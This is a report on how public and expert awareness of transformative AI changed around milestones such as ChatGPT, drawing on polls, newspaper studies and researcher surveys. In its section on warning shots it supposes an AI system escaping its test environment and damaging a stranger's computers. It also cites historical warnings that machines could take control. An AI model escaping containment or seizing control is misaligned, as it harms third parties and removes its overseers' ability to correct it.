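# Public awareness of transformative AI before and after visible breakthroughs

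## What do awareness and a visible breakthrough mean?

Public awareness of transformative AI is how far people know that artificial intelligence may change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and take that possibility seriously. The idea is much older than the systems that now make it plausible. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in print in 1983 that a "technological singularity" was inevitable, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which strongly influenced elite opinion. Outside elite circles, few people took the idea seriously. As late as 2024, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress that in public and policy conversations people often treated very powerful AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the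 big technology companies were seriously pursuing it.

People may come to take the prospect of transformative AI seriously through argument, or only after they see something happen. Which of these is true affects how early governments act and how many people prepare for the risks beforehand. Much of the evidence on AI comes from two recent episodes: OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and a series of AI incidents and public warnings between July and September 2026. Older movements, such as the campaigns against atomic weapons, provide comparisons.

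### Transformative AI and AGI

The definition of "transformative AI" in common use comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed test with three ways to pass:

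- AI that could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- Surveillance, weapons or some other AI technology powerful enough to drive such a transition directly.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, so a system could be transformative without being an AGI. Karnofsky imagined one that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. It might speed up science enormously while being very bad at nearly everything else.

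Neither "transformative AI" nor "AGI" is precisely defined. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody has made clear what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, concedes that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. AGI is even less well defined. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores ten abilities taken from human cognitive testing, each worth 10%. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not itself general. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that existing systems already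 are AGI against five families of definition, and found that only the family based on task performance supported it.

Differing definitions of AGI make polls harder to interpret. Two respondents who give the same date for its arrival may have quite different machines in mind, and two polls that describe AGI differently can't be used to show a trend.

### Five things that pass for awareness

Headlines about rising awareness of AI may refer to any of five changes. More people may have heard of AI, expect powerful AI soon, or worry about it. More may rank it high among competing issues, which political scientists call salience. Or more may act on it, for example by changing jobs, giving money, writing to a legislator, or joining a protest.

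People can expect transformative AI, worry about AI, or act on the issue without doing the others, so these are not successive stages of awareness. An investor can expect AGI within five years and look forward to it. A parent can worry a good deal about faked videos and think that all talk of AGI is nonsense. A student can join a protest because her friends are going. Fisher and Severini insist in particular on separating whether AI will transform society from whether it will help or harm, because people tend to skip the first question in their hurry to argue about the second.

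People can also take a possibility seriously without expecting it to happen. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and on that basis his organisation planned to make the risks a major priority. Awareness here therefore means more than having heard of AI, but it doesn't require believing that AGI is imminent.

The research covers the five very unevenly. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between what people think about something, how they feel about it and what they do about it. In its database of 189 studies of public opinion on AI, 88% of the questions concerned what people know or believe, 4% what they feel and 7% what they do. There is therefore a great deal of evidence about opinions but little about fear or action, which should not be inferred from opinions.

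### Milestones, warning shots and fire alarms

"Visible breakthrough" is just as loose, because it can refer to a milestone or a warning shot. A milestone is a publicly visible advance in what AI can do, such as a program beating a champion at the board game Go, and it need not harm anyone. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt action against a larger danger. If an AI system escaped from its test environment and damaged a stranger's computers, that would be a warning shot even if no action followed. It might well be a milestone too, if nobody had known that the system could do it.

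A fire alarm differs from a milestone or a warning shot because it is defined by its effect on a crowd. The term comes from Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He points out that a fire bell is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but everyone hears the bell and knows that the others hear it too, so anyone can walk out without looking foolish. The bell creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A milestone or a warning shot may not create common knowledge, however striking the event. Yudkowsky argues that there is no fire alarm for AGI.

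In this report, "demonstration" always means a public event showing that a technology works or can do harm, such as a bomb test or a televised match against a machine. The word for a march with placards is "protest".

### How researchers measure them

Most figures on public opinion come from repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters ask a new sample of people the same question each time. With a random sample of a thousand, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. Pollsters can use this method to measure the overall change in opinion, but not to identify who changed their minds. If the share of people who are worried rises from 40% to 50%, a tenth of the population may have become worried, or a quarter may have become worried while another 15% calmed down. Pollsters can distinguish these cases with a panel, in which they interview the same people each time. However, some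 panel members drop out, and repeated interviews may make the rest think about AI more than other people do.

Both methods need a survey that asked the question before the event, and often there wasn't one. Dreksler and colleagues found few regular trackers of opinion on AI. Perhaps the most thorough was a monthly survey of a thousand Germans, which ran from 2020 to 2024. Sampling is often poor as well. Of 112 studies, 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments, and only 18% drew a random sample.

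Survey respondents also sometimes claim knowledge they don't have, so self-reports of having heard or read about AI may overstate awareness. The polling company Ipsos includes an invented politician in some of its surveys, and in 2022 about 12% of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about this person. Only 11% of the AI questions in the database offered "I don't know" as an answer.

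Measuring salience requires a different kind of question. Since the 1930s, Gallup and others have asked Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. This question can give a very different result from one about worry. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people how worried they are about AI, and 250 say "very", 450 say "somewhat" and 300 say they are not worried, so 70% worry about AI. When the pollster asks the same people for the country's most important problem, most name prices, health care, immigration or crime, and only 20 people, or 2%, name AI.

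Both figures are right, and nobody has contradicted themselves. The first question let people worry about as many things as they liked. The second made them pick one, and at least 680 of the 700 worriers picked something else. (If the next poll gives 3%, that is no news either: with samples of this size, chance alone can easily move the figure by a point.)

The wording of the open question matters more than one might guess. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly assigned about 900 Americans to one of four versions of it and counted the first problem each person named (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011).

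| What the question asked for | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world, supposing that nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

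The people in the four groups differed only by chance. Transformative AI is likewise a worldwide and mostly future issue, so the traditional wording probably gives the lowest figure that any fair question would. It is still useful for measuring salience, meaning what concerns people most now, but it is a bad guide to how serious they think a danger is.

Even as a measure of salience, the "most important problem" question is flawed, because people can stop naming an issue without changing their mind about it. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) shows this with a simple model. Each issue's score is how much it matters to someone multiplied by how much of a problem they think it is at present, and people name the issue with the highest score. Suppose someone gives AI 3 for importance and 6 for problem, which makes 18, and the economy 5 and 3, which makes 15, so they name AI.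 If a recession then raises the economy's problem score to 5, its total rises to 25 and they name the economy instead, even though AI still scores 18. Wlezien found the expected pattern in Gallup data from 1973 to 2000, where mentions of the economy rose as economic indicators got worse. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" does not help much. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found strikingly similar answers to both questions and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

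The size of the figure also depends on how finely the researchers sort the answers. Yeager and colleagues pooled all answers about the economy and jobs and got 49%. Washington University's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* counts single terms, and its top answer, "inflation", came from between 6.1% and 7.5% of respondents. AI's 2% looks negligible beside 49%, but beside 7% it looks like a minor issue that some people care about. Different researchers may also count an answer like "robots taking our jobs" under either AI or unemployment.

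Counts of searches and news stories are useful because they exist for every day, including those before the first polls. They measure attention. A search for "ChatGPT" may come from someone who is frightened or from a student who wants help with an essay, and a count of articles reflects what editors chose to publish. Google Trends, a common source, scales searches from 0 to 100 relative to the busiest point in the chosen period, so a large new spike makes all the earlier ones look smaller.

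The measures closest to action are sign-ups and headcounts, such as applications to a course, signatures on a petition, people at a protest or staff in a research field. But these also depend on what is on offer. A course that doubles its places and buys advertising will get more applicants whether or not the public mood has changed, and a research field can only employ as many people as its funding allows.

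### Before and after

Suppose worry about AI stood at 40% in the last poll before a milestone and at 52% in the first one after it. Campbell and Ross (1968), in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, a classic treatment of this problem, say the researcher must verify both that there really was a change and that the event caused it. Two polls are a poor basis for either conclusion. The rise may be partly sampling error, or the pollster may have changed the wording or the supplier of respondents. Something else that happened in the same weeks may have raised worry, or worry may have been climbing all along.

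Earlier polls help account for the last of these, an existing trend. If polls taken six months apart had found 28%, 34%, 40% and then 52%, the trend alone would have brought the last figure to 46%, so the milestone could explain at most 6 points of the 12-point rise. If the results had been 40%, 40%, 40% and then 52%, the milestone would be a much more plausible explanation for the whole rise.

A comparison group helps account for other changes happening at the same time. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) describe how the trend in road deaths changed after San Diego and Arizona introduced new driving laws. El Paso, Texas, made no relevant changes to its laws over the same period, and its monthly deaths showed no comparable shift. Better cars or more expensive petrol should have affected El Paso too, so the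 laws are a more likely explanation. In the invented poll, if worry had risen by 4 points among people who never heard the news, 8 of the 12 points could be attributed to the milestone.

People who haven't heard about a big AI release are hard to find, because the news spreads nearly everywhere at once. The closest substitute for a comparison group may be another question in the same poll, such as one about nuclear power. If worry about nuclear power also rose, the public had become more pessimistic in general or the sample had changed.

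Occasionally an event happens while a survey is under way, so some respondents answer before it and others after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, examine when the two groups can be fairly compared. The event must be a surprise, nothing else important may happen at the same time, and the early and late respondents must be alike. The last condition is easy to violate, because people who answer on the first day tend to be easy to reach. The preprint *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* draws on more than 45 million placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, in surveys from 40 countries between 2002 and 2024. The usual methods found an effect at more than double the 5% rate expected by chance, so a single striking before-and-after result deserves considerable suspicion. Bargsted (2025), in *The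 Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, explores adding panel data, which would let researchers compare each person's answer with their earlier one.

All these methods are best at detecting sudden jumps. If a new AI system changes minds slowly, as people use it at work over a year or two, the polls will show a gradual change with no break at the release date, and it will be very hard to tell how much of that change the release caused.

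## What did the public think of advanced AI before ChatGPT, and what did its release change?

Most Americans had heard of artificial intelligence years before ChatGPT. When a pollster raised the subject, many expected that within a decade a machine would be able to do almost any job, though they ranked AI near the bottom of a list of global dangers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In surveys after that date, people had heard more about AI and were warier of it than in earlier surveys. It is far less clear how much of this change the release caused.

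### Newspaper coverage from 1986 to 2016

Few pollsters asked about AI before the 2010s, so the longest continuous record of interest in it comes from newspapers. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched all of the more than 3 million articles the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016 and extracted about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three online workers to read each paragraph and mark whether it was really about AI, how optimistic it was, and whether it expressed specific hopes or fears, such as better health care or humans losing control of AI.

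Coverage shrank after 1987, at the start of a slump in the field that researchers call an AI winter, and reached its lowest point in 1995. From late 2009 it rose steeply. If spectacular feats by machines drove coverage, the rise should have come earlier. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and chess became one of the topics most closely associated with AI in the newspaper's articles from those years, but the steep rise began twelve years later. Fast and Horvitz do not claim to know why. They note that it followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of computer scientists at Asilomar, California, on the long-term future of AI. (Horvitz co-chaired the panel that met there, so he had reason to remember the story.)

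Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, and fears about jobs grew too. The loss-of-control trend rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph even if only one of its three readers had marked it. When they checked that rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were mistakes. Still, the fear of losing control also became more common on Reddit between 2010 and 2015, so the trend probably didn't just reflect the choices of one newspaper's editors.

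### What Americans told pollsters before 2022

In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether computers with artificial intelligence would do society more good than harm. More harm was expected by 39%, more good by 20%, and equal amounts of both by 29%. When the Monmouth University Poll asked 1,005 adults the same question in the spring of 2015, 42% expected more harm, 11% more good, and 43% equal amounts of both.

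Monmouth also found that 70% had heard the term "artificial intelligence", but only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments. Still, 44% were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. People who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard nothing, which suggests that the worry came from somewhere other than the news, perhaps films.

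Three years later, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked about something much closer to transformative AI. In June 2018, their survey for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, asked 2,000 American adults how likely "high-level machine intelligence" was by various dates. They described it as machines that can perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. *High-level machine intelligence*, the survey's chapter on the subject, reports median answers of a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. AI researchers at the time expected it much later. While 26% of respondents thought such machines would be good, 34% thought they would be harmful, including 12% who thought they could be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction.

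It is hard to believe that most Americans were aware of transformative AI four years before ChatGPT, as these figures suggest. Near the start of the same survey, each respondent rated five global risks from a list of fifteen. The chapter *General attitudes toward AI* shows that respondents rated harm from AI within ten years among the least likely and least damaging, alongside harm from synthetic biology. Their answers also implied that about eight of the fifteen disasters, each bad enough to hurt a tenth of the world's population, would happen within a decade. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people were choosing options near the middle of the scale, and the same habit could easily produce a median of 54%. Most respondents also did not realise that Google Search and Google Translate used AI.

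Many respondents may never have considered the question and given a number only because they had to. This is more likely than the survey write-up's more charitable explanation, that people may have expected the machines within ten years and the dangers some time later. To be aware of the possibility, rather than just guessing, respondents would have had to keep treating it as real after the survey was over.

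### AlphaGo and GPT-3

Two milestones might have changed this before ChatGPT did. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in a televised match in Seoul. In June 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text on almost any subject.

AlphaGo had little visible effect on Western polls. *General attitudes toward AI* collects several from 2017, the year after the match. Fewer than half of EU residents could recall hearing, reading or seeing anything about AI in the previous year. Nearly half of Americans were unfamiliar with AI, and only 9% of the British public had heard of "machine learning", the method behind AlphaGo. Nobody had asked these questions just before the match, so awareness may have risen somewhat, but it can't have risen to a high level, since most Europeans had either missed the news or forgotten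 it. Reactions in East Asia may well have been stronger. Fast and Horvitz's newspaper study doesn't help here because its data end two months after the match.

Few people noticed GPT-3, because OpenAI offered it to software developers and not as a finished product. Any effect it had on public opinion would also be hard to detect, since most of the surveys that researchers use to study ChatGPT began in 2021 or later, after GPT-3's release, and their "before" figures would already include that effect. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021) reviewed surveys from around the world and concluded that public awareness of AI was gradually rising, but did not tie the rise to any one event.

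ChatGPT ran on an improved version of GPT-3, so much of what it could do had been possible two years earlier, at least in rough form. The main novelty for the public was that anyone with a web browser could try it.

### Surveys from either side of November 2022

The Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated its earlier questions in the last week of January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. It found that 60% of Americans had heard of AI products such as ChatGPT. Since 2015, the share who had heard of artificial intelligence at all had risen from 70% to 91%, and the share who had heard a lot about recent developments had risen from 12% to 35%.

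Most opinions had barely moved. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, 41% expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 42% in 2015 and 39% in 1987. The shares who thought intelligent machines would hurt jobs or the quality of life changed by a point or two. The exception was worry about human existence, which rose from 44% to 55%. The margin of error was 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, so chance alone could produce a difference of 6 or 7 points between the two polls, but probably not 11.

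For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. Respondents rated how acceptable they would find it for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as granting a loan, diagnosing an illness or releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven decisions, the share who answered "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted humans to make such decisions without any AI involvement rose from 18% to 26%.

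The six-point rise somewhat overstates how many people turned against AI. The share who chose the milder answer, "rather not acceptable", fell slightly, so the total who found AI unacceptable rose only from 47% to 52%. Some people who already disliked the idea may have come to dislike it more. University graduates hardly changed their views, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions and men's for only one, loans.

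The Swiss survey provides no evidence about public views of transformative AI because its designers deliberately excluded the subject. Before answering, respondents read that AI meant systems in use today and their obvious further developments, and that they should leave aside "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have affected the answers by implying that worries about more advanced AI are unrealistic.

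Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, asked nearly 500 American adults in March 2021 and nearly 500 others in April 2023 how strongly they agreed with three statements about AGI. They described AGI as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. The 2023 group agreed more strongly that it was possible to build AGI, and disagreed more strongly that an AGI should have the same rights as a human being. Both groups weakly favoured building it, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

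This is the most direct evidence that awareness of transformative AI grew, but its two samples came from different companies, which is a serious flaw. Google closed its survey service in late 2022, so the researchers had to find their second sample through Prolific, according to Stony Brook University's account of the study, *What does the American public really think of AI*. People who sign up with Prolific to take part in online studies for money may well know more about computers than the average American, in which case belief in AGI could have risen between the two samples without anyone changing their mind.

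The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, studies opinion on AI systems that might have feelings. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli, 2024) describes its AIMS survey, which had one wave in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 respondents altogether. According to the Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*, Americans expected more harm from AI in 2023 than in 2021, saw more signs of a mind in it, and cared more about its welfare. This greater concern for AI welfare is compatible with Jones and Skiena's result, because someone can want people to treat a machine kindly without wanting to give it the vote.

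Other surveys found that views of AI had become more negative. In October 2023, CNBC found that 69% of American adults were uncomfortable with the idea of AI, up ten points since 2016, as *Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports. Ipsos found that AI made 52% of people nervous, up 13 points. The Stevens Institute of Technology's *Stevens TechPulse Report reveals increased pessimism about AI's impact on everyday life* (2023) reports that more Americans saw an upside to AI than a downside in 2021, but that this had reversed by 2023.

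In the Stevens polls, 47% of adults in both 2021 and 2023 had heard of AI and knew a little about it, and the share who had never heard of it was 11% in 2021 and 12% in 2023 (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2023). In Monmouth's polls, the share who had never heard of AI fell from 30% in 2015 to 9% in 2023. Comparing different pollsters is risky, but together these figures suggest that most of the people who would hear of AI had already heard of it by 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

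Researchers disagree about whether surveys show that opinion turned against AI. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether people are more positive or negative about AI and on how that is changing. The disagreement is partly about which opinions to count. Someone who thinks a computer should never decide a prisoner's release may still expect AI to do society as much good as harm, so a Swiss survey on the first question and an American survey on the second can differ and both be accurate.

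### Pew's series from 2021 to 2026

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the latest survey, of 3,488 adults, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Pew finished interviewing on 28 June 2026, just before that summer's AI incidents, so they did not affect the 52% figure.

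Concern rose at different times in different age groups. Among people aged 30 and over, it rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, as one would expect if ChatGPT and the publicity that followed had caused a single, lasting rise in the share who were worried. Adults under 30 kept growing more concerned after 2023, and in 2026 a majority of them (55%) were more concerned than excited for the first time.

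Pew doesn't explain the difference, but jobs are a plausible reason. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the US over the next twenty years rose from 61% to 73%, compared with a rise from 64% to 71% among all adults. A 23-year-old looking for a first job has more reason to worry about this than a 60-year-old, and the worry could grow with each year of bad news about hiring, even without a new AI milestone.

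Part of the rise among the young may also reflect new people entering the group. By 2026, almost everyone who was 25 or older in 2021 had left the under-30 group, and people who had been 13 to 17 had joined it. These newcomers had spent some of their school years with ChatGPT, and if they entered adulthood already worried, the figure for under-30s would rise even if no individual became more worried.

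### Did the release cause the change?

Most of these surveys were far apart, so many events other than ChatGPT's release could have caused the changes between them. In 2022 several companies released image generators, including DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which turned a line of text into a convincing picture. That June a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told the press that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, which is an obvious alternative explanation for any change in a survey about sentient AI. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT.

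On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, were among those who signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. For newspaper readers with no interest in chatbots, the news that the people building AI thought it might cause human extinction was probably more striking than anything ChatGPT could write.

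| Survey | Before | After | Other events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll | March–April 2015 | January 2023 | AlphaGo, GPT-3, image generators |
| Jones and Skiena | March 2021 | April 2023 | Image generators, GPT-4, pause letter |
| Baumann and colleagues | January–February 2022 | July–August 2023 | Image generators, GPT-4, both letters |

The letters' effect on public opinion is difficult to measure because pollsters wrote many of their questions in response to them. On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter, almost 70% of respondents to a YouGov poll supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, according to Reason magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran a similar poll of 2,444 Americans on 14 April to check the result. Neither poll could show a change, since nobody had asked Americans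 about a pause before someone proposed one. In mid-May, two weeks before the extinction statement, 61% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI could threaten the future of civilization. That is slightly higher than Monmouth's 55% in January, but the question was different and the gap could be due to chance.

Monmouth's second poll came before GPT-4 and both letters, so they can't have caused the rise in worry about human existence from 44% to 55%. ChatGPT may not have caused it either. Spread evenly over nearly eight years, the 11-point rise is about 1.4 points a year, and newspaper articles and Reddit comments about losing control of AI were already becoming more common before 2016. With no poll in between, we can't tell whether worry climbed slowly from 2015 or jumped in the eight weeks before the second poll.

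Monmouth's other questions at least help to rule out general pessimism as the cause. The shares of Americans who expected AI to hurt jobs and the quality of life stayed the same, but they should have risen too if the pandemic and high inflation had made people gloomier about everything.

Pew's results are better evidence that concern changed around the release. Most of the rise among people over 30 came between 2021 and 2023, whereas a long upward trend should have continued at much the same pace afterward. This points to one or more events in those two years, but it can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from those of GPT-4, the image generators or the letters. These effects may be impossible to separate in practice, because the pause letter named GPT-4 and its readers had been hearing about ChatGPT for four months. A letter with the same wording in 2021 would probably have reached far fewer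 people.

### Using ChatGPT or reading about it

If the release did change public opinion, it may have been because people tried ChatGPT and drew their own conclusions, or because they absorbed the views of journalists and public figures.

News coverage of AI grew. The share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI roughly tripled during the boom. Baumann and colleagues suspect that stories about chatbots' errors and biases made the Swiss more sceptical, though they stress that their survey doesn't establish causes. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a study of newspaper headlines before and after ChatGPT's launch, which found that coverage of AI increased and its tone became more negative.

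The best test of whether the news changed minds comes from the Netherlands. For *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) returned to the same people several times during 2023 and recorded which newspapers and news sites they read. They also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from those outlets and used software to score how positive or negative each one was. They estimated what each person had seen by multiplying how often the person read an outlet by how much it had published on ChatGPT in the previous four weeks.

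In January and February 2023, 56% of the 1,212 respondents had heard of ChatGPT. Of those who hadn't, 38% learned of it by the spring, 39% of the rest by the summer, and 28% of those still unaware by the autumn. If we ignore dropouts, these rates would bring awareness to about 88% within a year of the launch. Reading the news sped this up. The researchers' model predicts that, other things being equal, 54% of people with high exposure to articles about ChatGPT would learn of it between one survey wave and the next, compared with 45% of those with low exposure.

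But the news had no detectable effect on what people thought of ChatGPT. Respondents who read more negative articles did not become more negative about its effect on society, and those who read articles that made it sound powerful did not come to expect a bigger effect. Over the year, respondents became slightly more positive about ChatGPT and expected it to change society less. The articles showed no overall trend in tone.

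This is strong evidence against the idea that newspapers frightened the public, but it has limits. Dubèl and colleagues began in earnest after the launch, so they missed any change in the first two months after it. They also measured reading habits only once, and did not analyse what people saw on television or social media. Their findings are compatible with the Swiss ones if most of the alarm came very early, or if the Dutch grew used to a helpful chatbot while the Swiss kept objecting to computers making decisions about prisoners and patients.

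The evidence on the effect of using AI tools is weaker. By summer 2023, 45% of Swiss respondents had tried ChatGPT. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) surveyed 2,203 Americans in early April 2023. Two-thirds of them had never used an AI tool, according to *AI Users Support a Pause As Singularity Fears Ramp Up*, a write-up of the results. Among respondents, regular users were more likely than other people to be concerned that current systems could achieve AGI. Using the tools may have impressed them, but people who already took AI seriously were also more likely to try them. Since most Americans hadn't used an AI tool, first-hand experience can't explain most of the change in opinion by that spring.

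Monmouth's results by age also count against a simple theory that exposure causes alarm. Awareness of AI grew most among adults under 35, where the share who had heard a lot about it rose from 12% to 45%. The share of this group worried about AI's threat to human existence rose only 4 points, from 42% to 46%, compared with 12 points in each of the two older groups. The subsamples are small and the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that fear grew most among the people who heard the most about AI.

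### Transformative AI, or only chatbots?

People certainly learned about ChatGPT. By August 2023 only 4% of the Swiss had never heard of it. But awareness of chatbots is a poor measure of awareness of transformative AI, and most of the survey questions cover only everyday uses. Pew asks about AI "in daily life". CNBC described programs that could mimic human thinking and perhaps replace human activity "in a number of areas", which fits a chatbot that answers customers' complaints. Someone who doesn't expect AGI can still be more concerned than excited about AI because of faked photographs, cheating in schools or a worse job market.

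Three of the surveys do concern more powerful AI, and all three shifted toward greater awareness. Monmouth's respondents worried more about human existence, Jones and Skiena's were more convinced that AGI is possible, and the Sentience Institute's expected sentient AI sooner than they had in 2021. In the Morning Consult poll, about three in five had seen, read or heard at least something about AGI, and two in five knew of the "singularity". Those figures are high for terms that had mostly been used by specialists, and some respondents probably claimed knowledge they lacked. Without an earlier measurement, nobody can say how much of the real awareness was new.

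The short timelines people gave in 2023 are not enough to show that they had begun to take very powerful AI seriously, because the public had already been willing to predict it within ten years when hardly anyone was talking about it. In 2018, before GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the median American put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 at slightly better than even. In 2023, the Sentience Institute's median respondent expected sentient AI in five years, also by 2028. The two surveys asked different questions, and sentience is different from high-level intelligence, so the comparison doesn't prove that expectations stood still.

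## Did AI researchers see the advances coming?

In 2018, AI researchers thought that machines able to do almost any job were several decades away, much later than the public expected. A handful of scientists had written about such machines since the early 1950s, but the field as a whole paid little attention. Researchers made their largest recorded revision to their forecasts after ChatGPT's release, at about the same time as everyone else.

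### Warnings from Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 talk that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control systems, warned in the journal *Science* that people might be unable to stop a fast machine in time, so they should make sure its purpose was the one they really wanted. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, argued that a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion.

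Other writers reached a similar conclusion by extrapolating from history. Fisher and Severini cite the historian Henry Adams, who started from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1993 Vernor Vinge added that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build a superintelligent machine, because whoever did so would gain so much.

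Very little research followed. The machines of the 1960s were too weak for anyone to test ideas about controlling a superhuman one, and the subject later became awkwardly associated with grand predictions about the future. One of its best-known advocates, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, dated the "Singularity" to the mid-2040s and also predicted that intelligence would spread out from Earth and saturate the universe. Critics called this religion, and according to Fisher and Severini, some others who expected transformative AI distanced themselves from the movement's language. An ambitious young computer scientist probably had little to gain by joining in. The first organisation to specialise in the dangers, which Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, worked mostly outside universities. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave academics a long, careful version of the argument that they could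 cite or attack.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The median expert gave even odds that it would arrive by some time between 2040 and 2050 (Müller and Bostrom, 2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). Part of the sample had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, so the respondents probably took the idea more seriously than computer scientists in general did.

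### Four surveys of researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, which the project ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. In every round, Grace and her colleagues wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* mainly asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it. Some respondents estimate the years by which the probability of reaching this point will hit certain levels, while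 others estimate the probability of reaching it by certain years. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year summarizes the group's answers and may match few individuals' own forecasts.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
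| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2137 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

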